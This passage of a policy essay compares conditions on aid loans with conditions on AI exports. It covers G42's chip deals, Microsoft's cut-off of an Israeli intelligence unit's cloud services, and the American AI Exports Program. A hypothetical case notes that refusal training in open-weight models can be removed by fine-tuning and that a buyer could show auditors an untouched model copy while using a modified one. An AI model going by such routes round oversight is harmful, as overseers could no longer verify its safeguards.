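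The new control also limits the freedom that G42 gained in July, because the July exemptions do not override licence requirements, such as this one, that are based on how the chips are used or who uses them. G42 can therefore buy chips without a licence but appears to need one to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The Bureau still depends on G42 to investigate its customers and report what it finds.

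The Bureau added the licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it sees a higher risk of diversion there. The rule exempts American-owned companies in those countries, so it gives more weight to the owner's nationality than to the data centre's location, as did the July demand that G42 become American.

The November rule also formally ended the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. The Diffusion Rule divided the world into three groups: close allies could buy chips freely, a middle group that included the UAE faced limits on quantity, and countries of concern were shut out. It also introduced a control on exporting the weights of certain advanced closed models.

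Companies did not generally have to comply with the rule until 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it. The text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, and Morrison Foerster says that companies were unsure which parts still applied. The Bureau now says it never enforced the rule, so the episode provides no evidence on whether recipients would have accepted limits on quantity or kept the required security standards. It does show that an exporter can change its mind and withdraw its own conditions. The November rule also removed the control on model weights, the part that applied to models themselves.

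### Does the promise of more chips discipline buyers?

G42's behaviour is the best evidence that buyers take the threat of losing future chip supplies seriously. The company gave up Huawei equipment and Chinese investments, moved much of its work to Microsoft's cloud and offered to let American officials monitor its chips. According to TNW, which cites Bloomberg, G42's leaders have begun early talks on letting US firms buy more than half of the company, so that it can keep receiving chips after April 2027. G42 has not confirmed the talks.

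Most of these concessions were single, visible acts that G42 made while waiting for something in return. Ghana similarly offered its cocoa company for sale once the IMF made the offer a condition of its next review. Turning away disguised Chinese customers for years is a harder test, because each one would bring in money and few outsiders would notice if G42 accepted them. Nobody has published evidence on whether G42 keeps turning them away.

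The main argument against relying on future supply is that the buyer may not believe the United States would cut it off, because the United States has many reasons not to. The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion there. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, noted that the July change would create revenue for American technology companies. Microsoft and NVIDIA had lobbied against the Biden administration's rules, arguing that allies would turn to China instead. Chavez warns that Gulf money could eventually shift leverage to the Gulf, because American companies that depend on it may avoid raising awkward questions about human rights or governance.

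The July decision supports this concern. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the change partly by the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion. But it also cited Emirati support in the war with Iran and mentioned the promise of matching investment in American data centres. In April, G42's new monitoring system was still only under discussion. Kenya seems to have learned from similar leniency by the World Bank that it did not need to comply fully.

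Democrats suspect that Emirati investment bought access to chips. Days before Trump's inauguration, an investment vehicle linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and G42's chairman, bought 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX, an Emirati state-backed investor, later used that company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment. The July rule provided for favourable review of MGX's chip applications. Helberg has rejected the suggestion that the investment bought access to chips, and TNW notes that nobody has made a finding of improper conduct. But even without corruption, a buyer with so many ties to the seller has less reason to expect its supply to be cut off.

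The United States has also become less strict with China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips bound for China with case-by-case review. An Emirati company might reasonably doubt that Washington would cut off its supply for renting Chinese customers computing power that Washington might have licensed anyway.

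The November rule is evidence to the contrary, because it tightened controls despite the cost to American exporters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so the pressure for it may have come from outside the Commerce Department. But the five countries with new licence requirements do not include the UAE or Saudi Arabia. The first clear test of the threat in the Gulf will probably come when a data centre there is found serving a Chinese company without a licence, or when G42's exemption runs out.

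If G42 becomes American, the US government will have given up that expiry date in exchange for an owner it can take to court. This could be a good trade, since an American parent company could replace G42's managers and would risk its own business if they broke the rules. Much depends on what counts as a US company, which the July rule does not define. Bloomberg's sources mention setting up a new US entity as one option. If that were enough, G42 could meet the condition by changing its legal address while the same people kept running the same data centres in Abu Dhabi.

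## Microsoft's cut-off of an Israeli military unit: conditions on a hosted service

G42 could keep running the American chips it already has even if the United States cut off further sales. A customer of a hosted service has less protection, because the supplier owns the machines and can cut off access. Microsoft did this in September 2025, when it disabled some cloud storage and AI services for Unit 8200, which collects electronic intelligence for the Israeli military.

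### What the terms forbade

The services ran on Azure, the platform through which Microsoft rents out storage, computing power and AI tools. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) described its dealings with Israel's defence ministry as a standard commercial relationship, under the same terms as any other customer's. Those terms require human oversight and access controls for AI, and forbid customers to use the services to harm people or to affect them in any way the law prohibits.

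These rules are hard to apply to an army at war, which routinely harms people and will usually say it does so lawfully. A ban on mass surveillance is more specific. In August 2025 Microsoft said that its standard terms prohibited customers from storing phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians.

In the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Microsoft also gave the Israeli government emergency support beyond their commercial agreements to help rescue hostages. It approved some requests and refused others.

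### What the Guardian and its partners reported

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian published an investigation with the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on internal Microsoft documents leaked to the Guardian.

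Unit 8200 had previously stored the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects, and its own servers could not hold much more. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won support for a separate, customised area within Azure, where the unit could then store the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank. Sources in the unit described the goal as "a million calls an hour".

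By July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, and smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. Dozens of army units rented Azure services, so outsiders could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

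Microsoft replied that it had worked with the unit on cybersecurity and had never been aware of the surveillance. An intelligence source found this hard to believe, because the unit had told Microsoft's Israeli staff that it was running out of space for audio files. After publication, the army denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's later findings.

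### What Microsoft could see

Microsoft had already investigated once, after an Associated Press report carried by SecurityWeek found several Azure subscriptions tied to Unit 8200 in the company's internal data. Microsoft interviewed dozens of employees, hired an outside firm, and announced in May 2025 that it had found no evidence of harm to people or of a breach of its terms. Fortune noted that Microsoft did not name the firm or release its report.

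The second review began on 15 August, nine days after the Guardian's article, under the law firm Covington & Burling. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to staff on 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said which records the company had examined. His message, the May statement and the Associated Press report together show fairly clearly what a cloud supplier can know about a customer.

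| Information | Could Microsoft see it? |
|---|---|
| Which subscriptions had ties to Unit 8200 | Yes, in its internal data |
| How much storage the ministry used, and in which country | Yes |
| Whether the ministry used AI services | Yes |
| What Microsoft's own staff wrote about the work | Yes, in emails and other messages |
| What the stored files contained | It did not look, because of its privacy commitments |
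| What the army did with Microsoft software on its own servers | No |
| What the ministry did on other companies' clouds | No |

Smith cited as evidence the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Both appear in Microsoft's business records, so the company probably had much of this evidence when it cleared the ministry in May. But Microsoft could not tell from a bill for thousands of terabytes whether the files were phone calls or drone footage. Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not access under its own privacy commitments.

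Microsoft faced obstacles besides privacy. According to *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, an analysis by the Institute for Human Rights and Business, the first review cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least". The head of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary later left, as did senior staff in its governance department. Microsoft had also expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, so employees who suspected a breach had little commercial reason to report it.

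### How long the cut-off took

Microsoft acted in September 2025, about three years after Unit 8200 began storing calls on Azure in 2022 and 50 days after the Guardian published its report. Fifty days is quick for a decision against a government, but it gave the unit enough time to move its data.

The transfer allegedly began the day after publication. The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland* (2025) describes internal screenshots that whistleblowers gave to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group. The group says the screenshots show that Microsoft greatly increased the ministry's storage quotas, which limit how much data an account can move at once. It says the unit could not otherwise have moved so much data to Israel so quickly. It also accuses Microsoft of concealing evidence from European regulators.

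Microsoft answered that customers own their data, that the transfer was this customer's choice, and that the transfer had not impeded the investigation. The last point is plausible, because the investigators relied on business records rather than the recordings. Microsoft did not explain in its reply why it had raised the quotas. It could presumably have refused to raise them while it investigated, but keeping a customer's files because of a newspaper report would have alarmed other governments that use Azure.

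Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, says the company also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms. The ministry evidently failed to persuade Microsoft. Smith's message and the summary both say that the evidence supported "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, but neither says outright that the unit broke the terms.

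### What stopped and what kept running

Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) reports that the unit lost large-scale data processing and AI tools for analysis, but that Microsoft remained a key supplier to the army. Smith told staff that the company's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. The 2026 summary still lists Azure cloud and AI services, including translation, among the products Microsoft sells to the defence ministry.

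*Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) quotes Israeli military officials who told Israeli news outlets that the unit had backed up the data before the cut-off and that the army's operations had suffered no damage. The officials had an obvious reason to play down the loss, and a later court case casts some doubt on their account.

In October 2026 The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported on the American prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a Gazan accused of taking part in the attacks of 7 October. Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, had given the FBI copies of six recorded phone calls. It then told the FBI that Israeli authorities had been unable to reach the originals since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked the cloud services that held them. The report comes from a small news site, and the court had not ruled on whether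 prosecutors could use the copies. If the report is accurate, the backup was incomplete, and the cut-off deprived Israel of some data and obstructed a use that few people would call mass surveillance. This can happen because a supplier that cannot look inside an account cannot easily separate the evidence in a criminal case from the other data.

### Where the data went

Microsoft says the customer ended up storing the data with another provider. Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* says the unit had kept up to 8,000 terabytes in the Netherlands and cites sources who thought the data might be moving to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the army commented, so the destination is unconfirmed.

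Microsoft's condition held on its own servers, but because the unit moved to a new host, whichever company that was, the condition may not have reduced the surveillance for long. Israel Hayom expected the change of supplier to take time, and a delay has some value. For a lasting effect, the new host would have had to impose the same condition and be willing to enforce it.

Israel's other cloud suppliers may not be able to cut off service as Microsoft did. In October 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that the contract for Project Nimbus, under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli government, bars both companies from suspending Israel's access even if its use breaches their terms of service. +972 Magazine describes documents from 2022 in which Israel's Justice Ministry warned that foreign courts might order cloud companies to restrict services to the country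 over human rights violations. A customer that expects a cut-off, and is large enough to attract several bidders, can try to negotiate a contract that forbids one.

### After the cut-off

Microsoft closed its inquiry in June 2026 with five changes, including stricter checks before it signs national security contracts and an anonymous channel for employees to report concerns. These two changes address weaknesses in this case, because staff in Israel knew more than headquarters did. But The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* points out that nobody examined the contents of the military data and that the inquiry's summary does not mention the departures in Israel. Shareholders had rejected a proposal on the company's human rights checks, though it won 26% of the vote, according to Business & Human Rights Centre's *International law experts caution Microsoft of potential civil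 and criminal liability*.

European data protection law may give Microsoft a stronger incentive to watch its customers. The Irish complaint asks for a fine in the highest band, which can reach 4% of worldwide annual turnover, or about $11 billion for Microsoft. That is far more than the company hoped to earn from Unit 8200. A fine on that scale is unlikely, and the Irish regulator was still assessing the complaint in December 2025. IHRB nevertheless reports that Microsoft was alarmed by the legal risk of having the servers in Europe. The location of the data centre thus gave a third country some influence over a contract between an American company and the Israeli army.

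A second complaint followed in the Netherlands on 7 December 2026. Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli 'apartheid' via military permit app* reports that two campaign groups, Eko and The Rights Forum, want the Dutch regulator to investigate Al Munasseq, an app through which Palestinians apply for Israeli permits to work, pray or see a doctor. The groups say Microsoft's Dutch servers handle the app's monitoring, security and authentication. Users must send a selfie and switch on location tracking to prove they have returned to the West Bank, according to Yakın Doğu Haber's *Sızdırılan belgeler Microsoft'un İsrail'in gözetleme altyapısındaki rolünü ortaya çıkardı*, a Turkish report based on a Politico article.

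Microsoft promised to look into the allegations and said it does not monitor customers' activity, for reasons of data protection. The Dutch complaint, like the Irish one, relies on whistleblowers. More than a year after the cut-off, outsiders were still learning about possible breaches from Microsoft's employees rather than the company.

### When the customer rejects the terms

The Israeli ministry accepted Microsoft's terms and then apparently ignored one of them. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense instead demanded that Anthropic, with which it had a contract worth up to $200 million, drop its conditions. Anthropic did not allow the department to use Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes.

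Anthropic refused in February. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products and gave the Defense Department six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with other military contractors. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law.

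OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of Hegseth's decision. It accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" but said that the contract kept similar limits on surveillance and weapons, and that its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safeguards. Whether those limits are as strong as Anthropic's depends on how OpenAI and the department interpret the contract and who decides what is lawful.

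This was a domestic sale, and the American government can punish an American company in ways that a foreign customer cannot. Israel, for example, could not have declared Microsoft a risk to the Pentagon's supply chain. But a foreign government can offer a large contract to whichever company asks for the fewest conditions. The speed of OpenAI's deal suggests that a supplier that insists on conditions its competitors don't require may lose the business without preventing the use.

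The department argued that elected governments, not companies, should decide what their armed forces may lawfully do, and this argument deserves some weight. Berger welcomes Microsoft's decision but asks how well placed technology companies are to make such judgements, and where they should stop. If Microsoft may withdraw storage from a surveillance programme, it could in principle also withdraw Word or Windows.

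### Does hosting make conditions enforceable?

Berger argues that suppliers such as Microsoft now hold a "kill switch" over state surveillance. He thinks this can be a valuable check, since courts tend to defer to governments on national security and an intelligence agency under pressure after a failure is unlikely to restrain itself. The Israeli case supports his claim that suppliers have this power. Microsoft needed neither a court order nor the army's consent to cut off the unit, whereas Meta had no way to stop Chinese military researchers from running Llama.

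The ability to cut off service is of little use against breaches that the supplier does not know about. Closer inspection would help, but an army will not keep secret intelligence on servers whose owner reads it. Hosted AI models may be easier to police than stored files, because a model has to process each request in readable form and an automatic filter can check it without any employee seeing it. A filter could catch a request to draft a blackmail letter, but it would have trouble catching a request to translate one phone call, which looks harmless unless the supplier knows that the customer is recording an entire population.

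Berger worries that cut-offs will drive security agencies away from private hosts, especially foreign ones. So far, Unit 8200 appears to have moved to another private company, which suggests that it still found hosting too useful to give up. But one source told +972 Magazine that buying servers would have cost the unit significantly less than moving its data to Microsoft. An agency with its own servers could run a downloaded model, perhaps a less capable one, that no supplier could switch off.

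## The American AI Exports Program: what its packages can bind

Microsoft could cut off Unit 8200 because it ran the servers. The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, promotes packages of American AI to foreign buyers, and some of these packages may hand the servers over to the buyer completely. According to the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), the programme is meant to spread American AI "technologies, standards, and governance models" and secure the country's "continued technological dominance". The programme's rules place hardly any conditions on buyers, although the mention of standards and governance models might suggest otherwise.

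### What a package contains

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up the programme, but the department did not invite proposals until 1 April 2026. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the rules. A pre-set consortium is a group of companies that offers a standing package, usually before it has a particular customer.

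Each package must cover five layers: hardware and cloud services, systems for preparing data, AI models, security, and applications for a field such as health care, education or defence.

Most of the eligibility rules concern the suppliers' nationality. The lead company must be American. American content should make up at least 51% of the hardware's value, and Americans must own at least 51% of the company behind the model. A foreign open-weight model can also qualify if an American company deploys, fine-tunes, secures and supports it. The rules exclude open-weight models made by developers in "countries of concern", which the law firm Pillsbury lists as China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under the Maduro regime. A package therefore cannot include DeepSeek's R1, though it is less clear whether an American derivative of R1, such as Microsoft's, could qualify.

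In exceptional cases, a foreign "national champion" may supply the main hardware or the models, but only for its own country. A company like G42 could then be one of the exporters and also answer to the recipient's government.

The Commerce Secretary consults other departments and then decides which packages serve the national interest. The criteria are compliance with the programme's rules, the aims of the executive order, national security and cybersecurity. The national security criterion covers the end use and the end user, but a consortium without a buyer yet can give preliminary information instead. The Commerce Department can therefore approve a package before anyone knows which ministry will run it.

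The chosen consortia may get introductions to foreign officials, faster review of export licences and referrals to government lenders. The department does not guarantee any of these benefits or the approval of a licence. Pillsbury notes that the Export-Import Bank, which lends to support American exports, launched an initiative in May to finance packages from the programme.

The department received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). It announced the first 33 packages on 16 November, having renamed the programme American SI Exports, for "Super Intelligence". *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one package, in which Salesforce, a business software company, offers AI agents that run on its own and other companies' models, using its cloud system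 on American infrastructure. A second round, due to open on 30 November, lets companies apply for support with a single deal without offering all five layers.

### Whose duties they are

The call for proposals places almost all its duties on the American side.

| Subject | What the consortium must do | What the foreign buyer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and origin | Meet the American ownership and content rules | Nothing |
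| Countries of concern | Keep their companies out of the consortium and its subcontracts | Nothing |
| Privacy and security | Describe the measures in the package and the standards they meet | Nothing, unless the sales contract adds a duty |
| Export controls | Identify likely restrictions and describe its compliance programme | Keep to any licence conditions that apply to it |
| Refusal training | Nothing | Nothing |
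| Usage restrictions | Nothing beyond export law | Nothing beyond export law |
| Fine-tuning after delivery | Nothing | Nothing |

The call has no provisions for refusal training, limits on what the recipient may do with the model, or control over later fine-tuning. It mentions fine-tuning once, as a service that an American company can provide to make a foreign open-weight model eligible. It also sets up no inspections or reports on how buyers use the packages.

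The security requirement covers measures to protect the software and AI systems in the package, such as access controls that keep intruders out. It does not fill this gap, because a police force could have excellent access controls on a system and still use it to track journalists.

Some packages will still come with conditions. A company that hosts a model will normally apply its own terms of use, and a consortium may have promised more in its proposal than the call required. Outsiders may find such promises hard to check, because the department intends to protect confidential business information in the proposals. But each consortium chose what to offer, and a company competing with Chinese suppliers has a reason to impose few conditions on its customers.

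The department examines the consortium before putting its package on the menu, which is something like a prior action for an IMF loan. But the programme has no equivalent of the loan's tranches, since no payment or review under it depends on the buyer's later conduct. A buyer that broke a promise could lose future chips or services, but only under export law or its contract.

A week after announcing the packages, the department set firmer terms for Qatar. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the department will authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and the rest are for data centres in Qatar run by American companies. The deal sets rules for physical access, remote access and customer checks, and the Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor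 compliance continuously. As in the earlier Gulf deals, these rules protect the chips and do not cover what the Qatari state does with AI.

Monitoring the export programme's buyers in the same way would take staff that the government may not have. The Indian news agency IANS reported in July that applications were three times what officials had expected (*US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026). Officials were already worried about having too few people for commercial diplomacy, let alone for checking on buyers afterwards.

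### A health ministry's package in its third year

Suppose a health ministry buys a package with a small data centre, software that collects hospital records, a language model that summarises them, security tools, and an application that shows doctors the summaries. The American suppliers write one condition for each layer into the contract. In the third year, after a violent protest, the interior ministry asks the health ministry for the names of everyone treated for a gunshot wound that week.

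The table shows which conditions the suppliers could still check by then, depending on who runs the system.

| Condition | US-run cloud | Sealed weights on the ministry's hardware | Open-weight model on the ministry's hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware: no use by Chinese companies | Yes, from the operator's records | Partly, while the machine runs the sealed model | Only through inspections or the ministry's reports |
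| Data: only medical staff see patients' records | Partly, from access logs | No | No |
| Model: refusals stay in place | Yes | Yes, unless the suppliers allow private fine-tuning | No |
| Security: the latest fixes are in place | Yes | Yes for the sealed software, but not for the rest of the network | Only through an audit |
| Application: health care only | Partly, from logs and filters | No, unless there is a filter inside the seal | No |

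With a US-run cloud, the suppliers need little help from the ministry to check the chips, the security fixes and the refusals. They can also test any newer model that replaces the original by the third year. They would have more difficulty with the interior ministry's request to search for patients with gunshot wounds. A trauma surgeon or hospital planner might reasonably run the same search, so a filter that blocked it would obstruct medical work. The logs might show an unfamiliar account opening hundreds of records, but someone would have to look for that. Microsoft had records of Unit 8200's storage for years without recognising what the unit was doing.

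Even if the suppliers noticed, shutting down the whole system could harm patients. They could more easily close the interior ministry's account, if it had one. If a health official had run the search and emailed the list, there would be no separate account to close.

Sealing the weights helps prevent tampering with the model but does less to protect the patients. The server must prove that it is running the approved software before it receives the key to the weights, so the suppliers can be fairly confident that nobody has retrained the model. But they cannot see the questions, so they would not learn about the search. The server's evidence also does not cover other computers the ministry has bought, and by itself it does not prove where the server is.

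These checks are weaker if the server has no outside connection. The suppliers could then use a key that expires every year and have a technician inspect the machine before renewing it. As with a loan paid in tranches, the ministry would have to satisfy the suppliers several times over the life of the system. A dispute over an inspection could also leave doctors without their summaries.

With an open-weight model, the ministry's own engineers decide what runs. The suppliers could ask to test the refusals in the third year, but the ministry could show them an untouched copy while its staff used a modified one. By then, the ministry might also have replaced the model with a newer one from a different developer. Fine-tuning a model on hospital letters can also weaken its refusals by accident.

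A local contractor would often do that fine-tuning. The call for proposals lets consortia use local partners for integration, training and maintenance without naming them, unless their names are needed to calculate the hardware's American content. The Commerce Department may therefore know who owns the model's developer without knowing who is changing the model.

It could also be unclear which American company should act. A consortium needs no particular legal structure, and the lead company's role is to submit the proposal and deal with the department. Before the call, IFP warned that consortia create uncertainty about who leads and who is accountable, and recommended letting American companies apply alone. In the health ministry's case, the model's developer might say that the application company was responsible for access to patient records, while the application company might say that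 the local contractor was. A sales contract could assign these responsibilities in advance, but the call does not require it to.

### How think tanks would change the terms

*Promoting the Stack*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) wrote before the call, gives a good reason to sell complete packages. If American chips run only American models for applications agreed in advance, the buyer has much less opportunity to divert the chips or use them against American interests or values. For example, a data centre that only summarises hospital records has no computing power to rent to a Chinese company.

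The final rules remove part of this advantage. A consortium must be able to supply all five layers, but a buyer may take only some of them, so the health ministry could buy the data centre and choose its own model. IAPS was also unsure whether a consortium could let a buyer use the system for purposes outside its proposal. Even a full package would not have stopped the search for gunshot victims, because the search used the American model and the approved application for almost exactly what they were designed to do.

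IAPS suggested that the department ask companies to document how they would prevent chips from being diverted and their services from being used to modernise an adversary's military. The call partly met this suggestion by requiring each consortium to describe its compliance programme. It left the details of security to the consortia, which can follow American standards or "comparable frameworks" suited to the market.

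IFP wants fixed minimum security measures for packages that give a foreign country direct access to large amounts of computing power. These could include customer checks, cybersecurity requirements and measures against chip smuggling. One of IFP's arguments is that companies would then be better prepared for changes in export controls. That worry was sensible, because three days after the first packages were announced, the Bureau of Industry and Security brought in its licence requirement for advanced chips going to Brazil and Indonesia, both of which IFP had named as priority markets for the programme. The rule exempts American-owned companies, which makes it easier to supply a US-run data centre in those countries than one owned by a local company.

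IFP's minimum measures would help with the hardware and security rows of the table but would do little for the others. The main metrics it proposes for the programme's success are commercial, such as how soon data centres open, how busy they are and whether customers renew. The health ministry could score well on all of them even after its model had lost its refusals.

IFP suggests including "sovereign evaluation" toolkits, hardware and software with which recipients could test American models themselves. It presents them as a way to win customers' trust, but they are also the most useful proposal for the model itself. A ministry that wanted to keep the model's refusals could run the same tests after every round of fine-tuning and discover any accidental damage. Suppliers would learn the results only if the ministry shared them, so the toolkits would not catch deliberate removal of the refusals.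 But they would help recipients find accidental damage that no licence or inspection is likely to detect, and an honest recipient would have no reason to object to them.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration should use the programme for economic statecraft rather than to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. A government has little leverage to impose conditions on a sale that would happen without its help. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. If the department asked the company to impose unpopular terms on a foreign ministry, the company could presumably give up the government's help and sell directly, unless the sale needed an export licence.

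The government's financial help is also limited. IFP estimates that the Export-Import Bank and the International Development Finance Corporation can together commit about $305 billion over six years, for projects of all kinds. It expects the largest American cloud companies to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. The government's money could still matter a great deal to a poorer country that private investors had neglected, and faster licensing could matter to a buyer that needs advanced chips. In those deals, the department would have its best chance of getting a recipient to accept conditions, as the World Bank got Chad to do before the pipeline was built.

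### Why recipients may object

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, promised the world a "trusted, sovereign AI stack" when the call opened, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026). Buyers and sellers may understand "sovereign" differently. IFP favours American-run cloud services partly because their subscriptions tie commercial success to "long-term dependence on American infrastructure", but a health minister could see that dependence as a reason not to sign.

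In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht distinguishes three dangers for countries that import AI. The supplier might keep raising prices or withhold its best models. It might restrict supply because it can use scarce computing power more profitably elsewhere. Or it might cut the country off entirely. Leicht thinks a complete cut-off is unlikely because it would badly damage the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business. But he understands why some governments want protection from it, and he notes Washington's growing interest in using technology deals to win concessions on other matters.

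That last concern is hard to answer with a promise of good behaviour. A switch that lets an American company stop the search for protesters would also let it, or a US government that could give it orders, stop hospital software during a trade dispute. The recipient has no technical way to allow the first use and block the second. A contract could list the permitted reasons for a shutdown and send disputes to arbitration, but a ministry would have to keep its hospitals running while it waited for a ruling.

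The main technical offers protect patients' privacy better than they protect the ministry against shut-off. IFP recommends combining data centres in the recipient's country with confidential computing, which would keep patients' records under local jurisdiction and hidden from the supplier. These measures do not by themselves give the ministry a right to keep running the model. Google's connected version of Gemini, for example, still depends on contact with Google. An isolated server removes that dependence, but this weakens the exporter's control.

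Leicht mostly recommends that governments keep alternatives available. He advises them to sign with several suppliers, build applications that can switch between models, and keep some computing power at home, including their own secure data centres for the most sensitive work. He also suggests that allies keep a developer such as France's Mistral available as a fallback, even if its models are somewhat behind the best. He does not think countries other than the United States and China can build leading models themselves, and he considers downloadable models an unreliable source of the best capabilities because developers may stop publishing them.

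This is good advice for a country that fears unfair treatment, but it would also weaken an exporter's conditions. Chad could wait out the World Bank's freeze because it had money elsewhere, and Unit 8200 had somewhere else to put its recordings. A ministry with a second supplier and a fallback model would be in a similar position.

How much weaker the threat is depends on the task. If Leicht is right that governments and companies will need the very best models to keep up with their rivals, losing access to American ones would hurt even a country with a decent fallback. The threat could then discourage misuse that needs those models, such as a sophisticated cyberattack. Searching hospital notes for gunshot wounds doesn't need them, so the health ministry could move that work to its fallback model and keep the American one for its doctors.

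## What the cases have in common, and where loans and AI differ

A ministry with a fallback supplier risks less by breaking its conditions. The table compares the cases on this point and on who held control, whether anyone could see a breach, and what happened.

| Condition | Who held control | Could the lender or exporter see a breach? | What it could withhold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural reforms under IMF loans | Borrower | Mostly, until the programme ended | The next tranche | About half met on time; meeting them barely predicted further reform |
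| Kenya: free the maize trade | Several parts of the government | Yes | Later tranches and other aid | Promised repeatedly, twice reversed, partly achieved after 1993 |
| Kenya: end price controls | Mainly the Treasury | Yes | Later tranches and other aid | Lasted |
| Chad: save and share out oil revenue by law | Chad; the World Bank partly controlled one account | Yes | Aid and, until mid-2006, money in London | Rewritten two years after the first exports |
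| Usage restrictions on Llama and Gemma | Recipient | Rarely | Almost nothing | Often lost downstream; rate of misuse unknown |
| Refusal training in downloadable models | Recipient | Only in published copies | Almost nothing | Easy to remove; share of users who do so unknown |
| Political restrictions in DeepSeek's R1 | Recipient | Only in published copies | Almost nothing | Two American companies removed most of them |
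| G42: no Chinese customers | G42 | Mainly through G42's reports | More chips | Large visible concessions; no published audit |
| Unit 8200: no mass surveillance on Azure | Microsoft | Only in part | The service itself | Enforced after about three years; the data moved elsewhere |

The American export programme is missing because its first packages are too new to have an outcome.

This table can't show how often conditions succeed, because Kenya and Chad attracted attention when their conditions failed, and few people write case studies of conditions that governments kept. But the cases do show that neither seeing a breach nor being able to punish it is enough to enforce a condition. The World Bank knew that Kenya had not freed its maize trade and paid anyway in 1984. Microsoft could have stopped serving Unit 8200 at any time after 2022, but did not know what the unit was storing.

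Economists have offered three explanations that bear on these results, concerning what recipients want, why lenders keep paying, and how bargaining power shifts after an investment.

### Do recipients keep only the conditions they want?

Tony Killick, a British development economist, set out the case for ownership in *Aid and the Political Economy of Policy Change* (1998). He argued that governments carry out reforms they consider in their own interest, and that lenders' rewards and penalties are usually too weak to change their minds. Dreher's *IMF Conditionality* (2006), a review prepared for the IMF's evaluators, reports a blunter version, close to Collier's, that lenders cannot enforce conditions on unwilling governments and that willing governments do not need them.

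The argument is hard to test because economists disagree about what ownership means. Dreher cites one definition under which a country owns a programme if it would have chosen similar policies without the IMF. Under that definition, a lender could find ownership but never create it. Another definition includes the technical and political ability to carry out the programme. Dreher points out that this makes the theory almost circular, since it then means little more than that governments carry out reforms when they are willing and able to.

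The IMF's own definition avoids this circularity because it depends on whether the responsible officials willingly accept a programme that they think is achievable and good for the country. A lender could at least ask them before paying, although President Déby's public praise for Chad's revenue law shows that their answer may be unreliable.

Whether the recipient wanted a condition explains much of the table. Kenya's Treasury kept the price decontrol it wanted, and Microsoft strengthened only the R1 refusals that suited its customers.

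Ownership does not explain why recipients sometimes comply with conditions they dislike. G42 gave up profitable Chinese ties to get American chips, and Chad returned to negotiations after the World Bank froze its account. Unit 8200 lost its service whether or not it agreed with Microsoft's terms. In these cases an outsider controlled something the recipient needed, and that control substituted for ownership until the recipient found another source.

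The theory also assumes that recipients know what they are keeping. Some of R1's political answers reappeared in a compressed copy of Perplexity's smaller model, though nobody had decided to keep them.

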